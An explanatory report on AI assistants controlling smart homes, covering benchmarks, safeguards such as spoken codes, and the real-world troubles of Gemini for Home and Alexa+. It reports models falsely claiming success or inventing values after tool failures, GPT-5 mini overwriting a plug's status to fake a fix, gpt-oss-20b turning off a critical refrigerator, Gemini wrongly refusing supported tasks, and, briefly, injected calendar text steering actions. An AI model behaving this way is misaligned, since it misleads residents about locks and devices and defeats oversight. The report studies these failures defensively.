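The last two events can be several seconds apart. In *SimuHome*, a test in a simulated home, GPT-4.1 often set lights to change over 2 or 3 seconds. The simulator measured the brightness immediately and counted these attempts as failures. When the simulator waited 3 seconds before measuring, GPT-4.1's success rate on indirect requests such as "it feels sticky in here" rose from 44% to 62%. An assistant that checks a lamp too soon could likewise report a failure that didn't happen.

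The gap is much longer with heating. A thermostat can accept a setting of 22°C at once, but the room may take an hour to reach that temperature. Until then, the assistant can accurately say "I've set the heating to 22" but not "the room is at 22".

### How false confirmations arise

A false confirmation happens when the assistant announces one of these events with evidence only of an earlier one, or with no evidence. The simplest cause is speaking too early. A model can write a remark and a tool call in the same reply, as in the Hugging Face example where "locking Home Office now" comes before the command. Because Home Assistant can start speaking after the first few words, the person might hear the remark before the lock receives the command.

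A model can also wait for the result and then misreport it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as a stock level or a sensor reading, and making the tool fail every time. In 14.1% of its answers to the main test's 688 questions, the model stated a value the tool had not returned or blamed an invented rule for not having one.

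The rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. Under the researchers' standard prompt, no answers were dishonest after a timeout or a server error. The rate was 45.3% when the tool returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out, 18.6% when the data was outdated or unavailable, and 8.1% when the result was empty but marked "ok". These results are a good reason to use an error flag, as Home Assistant does. The tests used questions rather than commands, but a voice assistant could also answer dishonestly when someone asks whether the oven is off and the tool returns "ok" with no usable state.

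A model may tell the user that a command succeeded even when the tool's failure is clearly reported. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which the models could see the record of the failed tool. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of replies still claimed success. The rate was 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the false claims came from tasks where the user pressured the model. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and it was also high when the user asked the model to hide the failure. It was close to zero for neutral and urgent requests.

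The two studies therefore agree better than their headline figures suggest. Few people ask a speaker to hide a failure, but "Just tell me yes or no, did the front door lock?" is an ordinary thing to say at bedtime. (The tasks differed between the kinds of pressure, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.)

Both teams found that a required format helped a lot. Sethi and colleagues made the model write a line stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before it answered, which cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. When the instructions told the model to check the result but gave it no named way to report failure, the rate was still 4.5% or more. Zhu and colleagues required separate fields for the status, the evidence, the limitation and the next step, and false claims of success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%. A voice assistant's software could check such a line, remove it before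 the answer is spoken, and play an error message if it contains FAILED. But every tool in both tests failed, so neither test measured how often the format would make a model report a real success as a failure.

Whether the person can check the result also seems to matter. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks, the model claimed to have done something it had not. For telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. Advani warns that a single setting of this kind doesn't prove the cause, but the explanation is plausible. Someone sitting beside a lamp will object if the assistant wrongly says it is on, but someone in bed can't see whether the front door has locked.

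Using a second model to detect false confirmations in the transcript works poorly. Advani tried five models with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to mark a transcript as successful when it closed with a confident sentence, as false confirmations do. Reading the device's state afterwards is a better check, provided the reading is up to date.

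### Gemini on Wear OS watches

In September 2026, dozens of owners of watches that run Wear OS, Google's watch software, reported that Gemini had stopped controlling their home devices. Gemini said that it had carried out their commands, but nothing happened (McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*). The person who first described the problem had it with all their devices, including lights, air conditioning and a vacuum cleaner. Most reports came from Pixel Watch owners, but some came from owners of Galaxy and OnePlus watches.

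The same commands worked through Gemini on phones and smart speakers, and the Google Home app could still control devices from the watch. The devices and the watch's connection were therefore probably fine, and the fault was probably between Gemini on the watch and Google's home-control service. Google had recently updated Gemini's home commands, but there is no evidence that the update caused the failure. The reports don't show whether Gemini never sent a command, sent one that got lost, or received a misleading "ok". Comparing the lamp's state before and after the command would have revealed the failure in all three cases.

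By September 18, Google had said that it had fixed the fault. That day, Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, described a different fault in Google's software for cars. Gemini was refusing home commands that had worked for months, and it told one driver that it could not control home devices "through Google Maps while driving". The stated reason may well have been wrong, but the driver knew that the air conditioning was still off. A watch owner who asked Gemini to turn off the heating on the way out might not have found out that it was still on until they came home.

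### When only some devices respond

Suppose someone in the example home says "good night", and the assistant should lock the front door, turn off three lights and turn down the heating. If only the lock fails, replying "Good night, everything is set" would wrongly imply that the door is locked, which matters most. The assistant should instead say, "The lights are off and the heating is down, but the front door didn't lock." It can then retry the lock alone, since undoing the other commands would just turn the lights back on and the heating back up.

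Partial failures become common as routines grow. If each device responds correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 fails is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The model can report which device failed only if the tool returns a result for each one. A single "ok" for a group of 20 lights, like an empty result, doesn't show whether any of them failed.

The model can also leave a device out. In the live-query results from *SMH-Bench*, where the simulated devices always carry out valid commands, GPT-5.4 succeeded at 94.0% of simple commands and 78.0% of commands that involved several devices or conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.3% to 81.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 87.3% to 52.8%. An omission doesn't trigger an error flag, because the model never issued the missing command. To catch one, software would have to compare the final state of the home with the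 request, for instance by listing the lights that are still on after "turn off all the lights".

### Sending a command twice

If a lamp doesn't acknowledge a command, software can safely resend "set to 60%" but not "raise by 20 points", because the lamp may already have carried out the command and could brighten twice. The table shows the effect of three Matter commands on a light that starts at 40%.

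| Command | Carried out once | Carried out twice |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 60% (`MoveToLevel`) | 60% | 60% |
| Raise by 20 points (`Step`) | 60% | 80% |
| Switch to the opposite state (`Toggle`) | Off | On |

Matter thermostats also have a command that raises or lowers the target temperature by a given amount, so resending "two degrees warmer" could raise the target by four degrees. Even a retry of "set to 60%", if it arrives late, can turn a light back up after someone has dimmed it to watch a film.

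One remedy is to read the lamp's state before resending a relative command. Another is to give each command a unique number and have the lamp or hub ignore any command whose number it has already handled. Home Assistant gives every tool call an identifier, but by default it generates a new one each time, so if the model itself writes the call again after a timeout, the identifier won't show that the call is a repeat.

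Someone who says "make it brighter" and hears nothing for four seconds will probably repeat the command, and the assistant can't easily tell whether they are impatient or want even more light.

### SimuHome

*SimuHome*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026 by researchers at Seoul National University, tests the whole loop, including commands scheduled for later. Its simulated homes contain up to 17 types of device with Matter-style controls, and the temperature, humidity, light and air quality in each room change gradually as the devices run. Some commands work only in the right order. An air conditioner, for example, has to be on before the model can set its fan speed. The simulator can speed up time, so it takes only moments to test whether a light comes on 45 minutes later, as scheduled.

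The test has 600 episodes covering six kinds of task, with 50 requests that the home can fulfil and 50 that it can't for each kind. The researchers first defined the correct outcome of each episode, then GPT-5 mini drafted a request to match, and two graduate students checked it. To pass a feasible control task, the model had to look up the relevant room and then produce the right final state, so that a lucky guess didn't count.

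The researchers tested 18 models, including two they trained further themselves. The table gives success rates on feasible requests for GPT-4.1, the best model without extended reasoning, and for the two models with extended reasoning.

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the home | 98% | 96% | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Indirect requests | 44% | 60% | 80% | 109 seconds |
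| Direct control | 84% | 76% | 86% | 79 seconds |
| Scheduling at a set time | 50% | 44% | 60% | 121 seconds |
| Scheduling around another device | 46% | 60% | 72% | 135 seconds |
| Making two devices' timing fit | 34% | 46% | 56% | 113 seconds |

Scheduling was the hardest task overall. GPT-5.1 did best at it but took about two minutes per request. GPT-4.1 took under 30 seconds, which is still slow for a smart speaker. A long wait is easier to accept when the command is due later in the evening, since the assistant could say "I'll set that up" and finish in the background, but it would then have to tell the person if it failed.

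Reasoning helped most when the times in a request contradicted each other, as in "in eight minutes, which will be 11:25" when 11:25 is not eight minutes away. GPT-4.1 handled 12% of these set-time requests correctly, and GPT-5.1 handled all of them.

### Why scheduling is harder than direct control

When a model makes a mistake in a direct command, it usually gets an error message and can try again. For the four models examined, over 40% of successful direct-control episodes included a recovery from an invalid call. A high score on direct control therefore partly reflects how well the model responds to errors.

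With scheduled commands, however, the model received no error if a command failed at its appointed time. The scheduling tool confirmed only that it had saved the commands, the first of the four events. A schedule that set a fan's speed without first turning the fan on would appear correct until it ran.

GPT-4.1's mistakes fit this explanation. A wrong device, a wrong command or a missing step accounted for 40% of its 85 failed attempts at feasible scheduling, and miscalculated times accounted for 25%. An immediate error message might have corrected many of these failures.

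The researchers then tried to get GPT-4.1 to find its own mistakes. Every five minutes until the scheduled time, the simulator prompted the model to review its plans, inspect the home and correct anything wrong. The simulator prompted another check right after the commands ran. In a separate experiment, a simulated user told the model when a device was not in the expected state.

| Task | Failed attempts | Recovered by self-review | Recovered after being told |
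|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling at a set time | 25 | 2 (8.0%) | 15 (60.0%) |
| Scheduling around another device | 27 | 5 (18.5%) | 15 (55.6%) |
| Making two devices' timing fit | 33 | 0 (0.0%) | 22 (66.7%) |

Self-review was also slow. It took an average of 64 steps for commands at a set time, compared with about 7 when the user reported the failure.

The researchers call the second experiment unrealistic because it relied on the simulator's record of the correct outcome, which a real home doesn't have. Software could still do part of this by saving the state that each schedule should produce, reading the device shortly after the scheduled time, and notifying the model and the person if the two states differ. This would catch a fan that never started, but not a schedule for the wrong fan, because the saved state would also be for the wrong fan.

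Telling a model that it had failed also helped less with other tasks. On indirect requests, GPT-4.1's success rate rose only from 44% to 54% when a simulated user responded to its failures with "Incorrect. Please review and try again".

Further training didn't improve scheduling. After the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 204 successful examples from GPT-5.1, its score for recognising questions about devices that didn't exist rose from 66% to 88%, but its score for coordinating the timing of two devices fell from 16% to 12%. They suggest having the model test a schedule in a sped-up simulation before carrying it out. This could reveal that a fan was never turned on, but it couldn't predict that someone would unplug the fan before the evening.

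### Newer models

As part of their test, Jung and colleagues ran newer models in *SimuHome*'s simulator. When people named the device aloud, Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved the goal in 81.0% of episodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 80.5% and human testers in 82.1%. The human testers did only slightly better, which suggests that some of the remaining failures come from difficult or debatable tasks. These averages combine scheduling with questions, direct control and indirect requests, so they don't show whether scheduling has improved.

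*SMH-Bench* does report automations separately. The best score for automations was 70.7%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the best score in each of the other six categories was at least 84%. The simulator checked whether each automation would start under the right conditions and do the right thing. *HomeFlow* (2026), which has 1,678 tasks in simulated homes, does not include scheduling.

The models of late 2026 probably plan schedules better than these did. But the scheduling tool sends no error message when the dryer fails to start, so a better model using the same tool still won't detect the failure.

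## Permissions, confirmations and other safeguards

No model handles every request correctly. The harm from a mistake depends partly on which devices the owner lets the assistant control and what has to happen before a device acts. A wrong command to the front door can matter more than one to a lamp.

### Which mistakes matter most

The table ranks some mistakes in the example home from mildest to most serious, supposing that the owner has also installed a burglar alarm.

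| Mistake | What could follow | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong lamp goes off | Someone sits in the dark | Yes, in seconds |
| The heating goes too low or too high | Discomfort and wasted energy, or frozen pipes in an empty house | Usually, within hours |
| The oven comes on | Wasted energy, or a fire if someone left something in it | Only before anything burns |
| The alarm goes off duty | Nothing, unless someone breaks in | Only before a break-in |
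| The front door unlocks | A stranger can walk in | Only before someone does |

The order of the last three is debatable, since a fire is worse than most burglaries. The direction of the command matters as much as the device. Turning the oven off by mistake ruins dinner, while turning it on could start a kitchen fire. Locking the door by mistake is usually harmless unless someone is outside without a key.

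The table is based on what these devices can do, not on recorded accidents. The errors from real homes described so far were mild, such as a robot vacuum that started by itself. The more alarming errors, such as the command to unlock the front door at bedtime, came from tests in which no real door opened.

### Limiting what the assistant can reach

The simplest safeguard is not to expose dangerous devices to the model. If the model has no access to the lock, a misheard word or a line from the television cannot make it open the door. Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models gives them access only to exposed devices and does not allow administrative tasks.

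If a lock isn't exposed to the assistant, the assistant can't answer "Is the front door locked?" either. An owner can sometimes get around this by exposing a separate sensor that reports the state of the door. An owner can also expose a script that turns the oven off without exposing the oven itself, so the model can turn it off but not on.

Google has set some limits of this kind for all users. Since March 2026, "turn off the kitchen" has turned off only the lights, so the command no longer risks stopping the oven. In January, Google let home automations arm a security system but not disarm it, and start and stop washers and coffee machines but not ovens. The January limits may reflect unfinished features rather than safeguards, since Google wrote "no disarm yet" in the release notes. By the end of March, people could preheat an oven by voice.

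### What agents did with more tools

A November 2026 experiment shows why a voice assistant should not get administrative tools. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) had language models manage a home through a power outage. The models had to charge the electric car before the outage, share out the stored power during it, and then return every device to its earlier state. They worked in a real copy of Home Assistant with simulated devices and more than 90 tools, far more than a typical voice assistant needs.

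The test covered nine models, three warning periods (four hours, one hour and none) and two prompts. Each combination ran 15 times with different starting charges, device faults and delays, for a total of

9 × 3 × 2 × 15 = 810 runs

The researchers wrote the first prompt, and an automatic method called GEPA rewrote it to improve the results. The table gives averages across the three warning periods for six of the models.

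| Model | Faults fixed, first prompt | Faults fixed, rewritten prompt | Essential power demand met, first → rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 96% | 94% | 93% → 77% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 94% | 84% → 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81% | 89% | 96% → 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 29% | 95% → 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37% | 4% | 92% → 94% |
| GPT-5 nano | 20% | 13% | 93% → 89% |

The results varied greatly with the choice of model. The prompt also affected them, though not always as intended. With the rewritten prompt, six of the nine models left more charge in the car's battery but supplied less power to essential devices. An owner who improves a prompt for one purpose should therefore retest it for the others.

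The study gives little evidence about how much one model's behavior varies when it repeats the same task, despite the word "unpredictable" in the title. The 15 runs had different starting conditions, and the published results are averages.

One error is more worrying than the averages. When a television plug did not reconnect after the outage, GPT-5 mini sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", then treated that status as proof that the plug worked. Reading a device's state after a command is normally a good way to catch a false confirmation, but it fails if the model can write the state itself. An assistant without a tool for changing the recorded status could not have made this mistake.

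In the other case, gpt-oss-20b turned off a simulated refrigerator whose description marked it as critical. The mark was only information for the model, and nothing in the software stopped the command.

### Labels on tools

The labels Home Assistant attaches to tools have the same weakness. Developers can set four of them, and Home Assistant assumes the least safe value for any they leave out.

| Label | Meaning | Default |
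|---|---|---|
| `read_only` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructive` | The tool can change or remove something that already exists | Yes |
| `idempotent` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `open_world` | The tool reaches outside Home Assistant | Yes |

A tool that reads the clock, for example, is labeled read-only and idempotent, but not destructive or open-world. The model receives these labels to help it decide when to call a tool. A model that misunderstands a request can still call a destructive tool, just as gpt-oss-20b switched off a critical refrigerator.

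The labels also do little to separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. Dimming a lamp changes something that already exists, so under the definition above, a tool that controls lamps counts as destructive, as does one that controls locks. An assistant that asked for confirmation before every call to a destructive tool would ask before dimming the lights.

A label limits what the model can do only if ordinary software enforces it. For example, a developer could write a rule that limits a guest-room speaker to read-only tools. A guest could then ask about the heating but could not change it, however they worded the request.

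### Codes for doors and alarms

For locks, the usual safeguard is a spoken code. Google's *Secondary User Verification* sets out the rules for companies that connect devices to Google Assistant, the predecessor of Gemini for Home. A request to unlock a door goes through these steps:

1. Google sends the command to the lock company's service.
2. The service replies with an error that means it needs a code.
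3. The assistant asks the person for the code.
4. Google sends the command again, this time with the code.
5. The service checks the code, then either unlocks the door or refuses.

Requiring a code to unlock a door is a much stronger safeguard than a label or an instruction in a prompt because the lock company's software makes the final decision. If a model writes an unlock command when the person asked to lock the door, the door won't unlock until someone gives the code. The request for a code would also alert the person to the mistake.

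Google requires a code to unlock a door, disarm an alarm, open a door, garage, gate or window, or switch a camera on or off. It does not require one to lock a door, arm an alarm or use an oven, though a manufacturer can add a code for any device.

Amazon's rules are similar. Alexa can't unlock a door until the owner turns the feature on in the Alexa app, according to Amazon's developer documentation (updated September 2026). When the feature was new, Consumer Reports reported that the owner also had to enter the Amazon account password, choose a code and speak it for every unlocking, and that three failures disabled the feature. The lock maker Solity (2026) still lists a four-digit code as a requirement. According to *Alarm.com Skill Enable secure commands*, opening a garage or disarming an alarm through Alexa also requires turning on an optional feature and using a four-digit code.

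With three attempts at a random four-digit code, a stranger's chance of guessing it is

3 / 10,000 = 0.03%

The code is much easier to guess if the owner picked 1-1-1-1, which Consumer Reports warns against. Anyone within earshot can also learn the code when a resident says it. The lock maker Schlage recommends changing it regularly. Schlage also says Alexa routines can include unlocking, so an owner who adds the front door to an "I'm home" routine should check whether Alexa still asks for the code.

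Spoken codes work less well for people whose speech the recogniser often transcribes wrongly. If it gets 8.5% of words wrong and the errors are independent, it transcribes a four-digit code correctly about 70% of the time (0.915⁴). At an error rate of 2.8%, it does so about 89% of the time. Digits are probably easier to recognise than ordinary speech, so the real gap may be smaller.

An assistant could recognise the speaker's voice instead of asking for a code, but a recording or a similar voice may pass the check. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* lets a manufacturer unlock a car after either a code of at least four digits or a sufficiently confident voice match.

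### Where Google and Apple stand now

What Google allows is less clear since its move to Gemini. Nuki, a European lock maker, says in an undated help page that Google Home doesn't currently lock or unlock doors by voice. It attributes this to the switch to Gemini and a limitation involving the code. The page still lists "unlock the front door" as a supported command, so it may be only partly up to date.

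Google's other Gemini products have had stricter limits than the old assistant. In a help page quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini for Google Home is out of beta*, Google says that the Gemini phone app can't unlock doors or do anything that needs a code, and directs people to the Google Home app. In an older forum thread, ElPell's *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google community specialist suggested that a watch owner switch the watch back to Google Assistant to open the garage. That would restore the feature, but households should not have to change assistants to use it.

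*From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) announced keyless entry for Google Home in November 2026. This may give people less reason to unlock a door by voice.

Apple has generally made people unlock their iPhone before Siri will open a door. They don't have to say a code aloud, but they lose much of the convenience of a speaker. Siri AI has only just reached Apple's speakers, in test software, so its rules could still change.

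### Asking for a yes

A spoken "yes" is a weaker safeguard than a code because anyone can say it, including a guest or a voice on the television. Google does not recommend it for security devices. It does guard against the assistant misinterpreting a request from an authorized person.

A confirmation question should include the details of the command. In one of Google's examples, a person asks to set the air conditioner to heat, and the assistant asks them to confirm a temperature of 28 degrees. The person never mentioned 28 degrees, so if the assistant asked only "Are you sure?", they might unknowingly approve a setting they don't want.

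In the example home, a confirmation seems most useful for turning on the oven. Turning it on by mistake is serious enough to justify a question under the earlier rule, but a code would be tiresome for someone with dough on their hands. The assistant could ask, "Turn the oven on to 200 degrees?" but turn it off without asking.

### Instructions in outside text

Researchers have shown that text from outside the home, such as a calendar entry, can steer an assistant's device actions. Requiring a code to unlock a door helps against this because the lock company's service won't open the door without it, wherever the instruction came from. Google sends Gemini users to the Google Home app for security actions that Gemini doesn't support, which has a similar effect because a person then has to carry out the action.

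Home Assistant's `open_world` label identifies tools that reach outside the system and might therefore bring in outside text, but the label only informs the model. Lamps and heating typically don't require a code, so their main protection is limiting which tools the assistant can use while it handles outside text.

### Limits in the device, logs and undo

Some safeguards still work when all the earlier ones have failed. For example, a door lock that relocks itself after five minutes limits the harm from a mistaken unlock command. If the door is unlocked at 11 pm and nobody notices until 7 am, it stays unlocked for five minutes instead of eight hours. The Nest × Yale lock has such a timer, but Google says it is off by default.

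A heating controller could refuse any setting below 12°C, and an oven could switch itself off after a few hours. These limits are most reliable when the device enforces them itself, because they then also apply to commands from an app or another assistant.

Google keeps a lock's activity history for up to 60 days, so a resident who finds the door unlocked in the morning can look up when it opened. Tracing the cause would also require the transcript and the model's tool call, which would show whether the smart speaker transcribed the request incorrectly or the model chose the wrong function.

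An "undo" command suits lamps and heating, but the software has to save their earlier settings. If someone says "turn off all the lights" and then "undo", a living-room light that was at 40% should return to 40%, and lamps that were already off should stay off. Undo is less effective for unlocking the front door, because someone may have come in before it is locked again.

### Can a model notice that something is wrong?

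A language model could also act as a safeguard by watching for dangerous conditions, such as an unlocked door in an empty house. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 4,400 examples, half of them normal and half with something wrong. The examples included 2,000 snapshots of a home at one moment and 2,400 sequences averaging about 400 events each. In one snapshot, the air conditioner was cooling the living room while the heater warmed it. In one sequence, a kitchen tap kept running after the resident had apparently gone out.

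The normal examples came from recordings of real homes and from GPT-5. The researchers created the faults by editing normal examples, so none was a real incident. Many of the faults were odd rather than dangerous, such as a mismatch between electricity meters.

The table gives results for five models. A good safeguard catches many faults and raises few false alarms. The false-alarm figure here is the share of normal examples that the model flagged.

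| Model | Snapshots: faults caught | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: faults caught | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% | 79.8% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 47.2% | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.3% | 37.5% | 61.7% | 54.0% |

By F1, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on sequences, with 67.6%. But half of the examples had faults, so a program that flagged every example would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of

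2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 66.7%

The best F1 score was hardly higher than what raising an alarm every time would achieve. GPT-5 had a lower F1 score but better distinguished faults from normal activity.

The models also had trouble identifying the devices responsible. Zou and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the number of devices the model correctly named by the number of different devices in its answer and the correct answer combined. If the air conditioner and heater are at fault and the model names the heater and the curtains, the score is 1/3. The best average score was 0.491 for snapshots and 0.365 for sequences.

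Even GPT-5's low false-alarm rate on snapshots would be a nuisance at home. If GPT-5 checked the house every hour, its 5.5% rate would produce about 1.3 false alarms a day, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate would produce about seven. Faults are also much rarer in real homes than in the test. If one check in 100 involved a fault, only about one in nine of GPT-5's alarms would be real. People would probably soon start ignoring the alarms.

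These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. In a small follow-up test, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 to 80.8% for snapshots and 71.2% for sequences. But detecting the most dangerous combinations often doesn't require a language model. An owner can write a fixed rule that sends a warning when the front door is unlocked and everyone's phone has left the house. Such a rule depends on accurate sensors, but it always gives the same answer for the same readings.

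## How Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Siri have worked in homes

Most of the tests described so far used simulated homes. Amazon, Google and Apple could provide better evidence, because households give their assistants billions of requests a year. But the companies mostly publish launch news, usage figures and lists of fixes. The rest of the evidence comes from reviewers and users who complain online.

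### Alexa+ and Amazon's usage figures

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025. By October 2026, members of Amazon's Prime subscription programme could use it free on Echo devices and tablets, in an app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Everyone else pays $19.99 a month. Amazon opened early access in India in September 2026 and in Japan at the end of October.

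That month, Amazon (2026) said that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and talking to Alexa two to three times more. "The new Alexa experiences" may include more than Alexa+ on home speakers. People who talk to an assistant more probably find it useful, although having to repeat commands also increases how much they talk to it.

Amazon says Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in Japan in a year, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a report on the Tokyo launch event. The older Alexa did almost all of this, because Alexa+ was only just arriving there. Customers in Japan also had nearly 30 billion exchanges with Alexa in three years, or about 10 billion a year. If each action took one exchange, home control made up roughly a quarter of the total. Telecompaper's *Amazon launches AI-powered virtual assistant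 Alexa+ in India* gives a similar total for India, over 9 billion exchanges a year.

None of these figures measures accuracy. If 1% of the actions in Japan had been wrong, the number of mistakes would have been

0.01 × 2.6 billion = 26 million a year

or about 71,000 a day. Amazon could still have reported the same 2.6 billion.

### Siri AI on Apple's speakers

As of early December 2026, Siri AI works on only one Apple speaker, the HomePod mini 2, and only with test software. Apple introduced the assistant in June and was adding languages by October 26, so people were already using it on other devices. Apple announced the speaker on October 13 (Hall, 2026, *Apple announces HomePod mini 2*). It costs $149, $50 more than the original did at launch.

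The HomePod mini 2 went on sale without Siri AI, and a software update on November 13 did not add it. A test version of the software for developers added it on November 30, according to AppleInsider's *HomePod mini 2 gets Siri AI, iPhone Duo face unlocks explained* (2026). To use it, developers also needed a paired iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features.

The reason is probably memory. The speaker has 2 GB, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2* (2026), and Siri AI needs at least 8 GB. MacRumors expected that only requests using personal information would need a paired device, but AppleInsider describes pairing as a requirement for any use of Siri AI on the speaker. It is therefore unclear whether a household without a recent iPhone could use Siri AI to turn on a lamp.

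In *HomePod mini 2's biggest missing feature finally arrives in beta*, Pandey (2026) expects the general release of Siri AI for the speaker in December, but on December 4 Jewiss (2026) wrote in *HomePod Mini 2 Review* that there was no planned date. Jewiss used the speaker in his kitchen and bedroom for several weeks and called it excellent for its size, but he reviewed it without Siri AI.

The full-sized HomePod may also get Siri AI eventually. MacRumors' *Will the Full-Sized HomePod Get Siri AI?* (2026) reports that a picture description on Apple's website mentions a "Siri AI glow", though the wording could be a mistake.

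### Gemini for Home's first year

Google has disclosed far more of its assistant's problems. Gemini for Home started to replace Google Assistant in early October 2025, according to Android Authority's *Google trims the fat off Home Brief* (2025). At first it was available only in the United States and in English. By late May 2026, existing users in 19 countries could sign up, unless they had a work account or a supervised child's account. Germany followed in June. In late November 2026, Google still called the programme "early access". It plans to retire Google Assistant from home devices in August 2027, which will force many households to switch.

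At launch, Google Nest Community told users that Gemini supported all the old assistant's actions. Android Central's *This Google Home update improves Gemini's voice assistant and simplifies AI descriptions* reported that some users nevertheless found Gemini less helpful. Google acknowledged in May 2026 that Gemini sometimes wrongly denied being able to do things it supported, so users could have thought it had lost functions that it still had.

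Google's spring notes also list fixes for ordinary requests. Gemini had mixed up morning and afternoon when setting alarms, and had responded inconsistently when people turned off a light by asking for a brightness of 0. In May, Google moved the whole service to a newer model, Gemini 3.1, so reviews from April and June describe different models.

In June, Google reduced accidental activations of Gemini for Home (McNeal, 2026, *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant*). It also made the speaker stop listening sooner when someone answers a follow-up question with "no thanks".

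On August 20, Google announced a Gemini for Home update that covered Spotify requests, messages broadcast to other speakers, and light controls. TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out* reports that users were angry that Google had not addressed other missing and broken features.

Two weeks later, *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that people could now combine a media command with a different kind of command in one request. But Google had already advertised this in its release notes in May, with an example that lowered the blinds, dimmed the lights, set a timer and started a podcast. The May version may have handled only some combinations, or handled them unreliably. Either way, a release note is weak evidence that a feature works in people's homes.

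The false confirmations on Wear OS watches also came in September. The October repairs included the changes described earlier to "stop" and to local control of Matter devices. In *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini*, Diaz (2026) described that month's update as much-needed help for a struggling assistant. Morgan (2026), in *Google Home’s new updates include smoother Gemini responses*, was more positive about the changes.

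By late November, the speed improvements for common home commands had reached all early-access users. Keverenge reported that some users were warming to Gemini, mainly because it responded faster. Their noticing the change is more convincing than Google's claim alone. But their reports don't show how much faster the assistant became in a typical home, and Google's April figure of 1.5 seconds was a maximum.

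The same update fixed two bugs. Gemini sometimes lost the context of the conversation when someone turned off the living-room lights and soon asked for them to go back on. It also sometimes replied that nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music.

### The wrong songs

*Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests* (Steele, 2026) collects Reddit complaints from November 2026 that are detailed enough to suggest where the fault lay.

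| Request | What Gemini played |
|---|---|
| "Yellow Submarine" by the Beatles | An album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine" |
| Lana Del Rey | A song with "Lana Del Rey" in its title |
| "Planet Caravan" by Black Sabbath | An album called "Black Sabbath" by Ryan Adams |
| "Invisible Touch" by Genesis | An album of that name by someone else |

Speech recognition probably did not cause these errors, because each result contains words from the request. The last two requests also came from alarms that a user had set to play particular songs. If the software had stored those requests as text, it would not have needed speech recognition. Gemini also seems to have sorted the requests correctly, since it treated each one as a request for music.

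In the Black Sabbath case, the assistant treated the artist's name as an album title and dropped the song's name. In the Genesis case, it kept the title but dropped the artist. The model may have put the words in the wrong arguments of its tool call, or the music search may have matched titles and ignored artists. A schema would not catch either error, because the albums exist. Google had not confirmed a cause when Steele wrote.

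Most of the complaints appeared within 24 hours, which suggests a change on Google's or Spotify's servers. However, almost a month earlier, a user had posted about getting remixes and acoustic versions instead of the songs they wanted. The August update, which Google said would improve the recognition of songs and artists, had therefore either failed to fix the problem or fixed it only briefly.

### Where the other faults probably arose

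The table matches Gemini's main faults to stages of a request. "Inference" means the symptoms suggest that stage, but Google has not confirmed the cause.

| Fault | Reported or fixed in 2026 | Likely stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker woke without its wake word | June | Hearing | Google's description |
| Alarms mixed up morning and afternoon | May | Choosing the value | Inference |
| Gemini denied that it could control lights | May | Choosing the function, or deciding to refuse | Inference |
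| Apple Music would not play | May | Carrying out the command | Google said it solved the problem with Apple |
| Watches falsely reported success | September | Carrying out the command and reporting | Inference |
| Gemini played the wrong songs | November | Choosing the value, or the music search | Inference |
| "Nothing is playing" while music played | November | Reading the current state | Inference |
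| A request to turn lights back on failed | November | Using the earlier conversation | Google's description |

It is unclear why Gemini lost track of the conversation about the lights. In April, Google had changed how Gemini separates new commands from follow-ups, which Google said would reduce unnecessary questions. The change could have made Gemini too likely to treat requests as new commands, including "back on". Or, if Gemini has a fast route for simple commands, that route may have handled the first request without passing it to the model that received the second. Home Assistant had a similar problem when it split requests between its template matcher and a language model.

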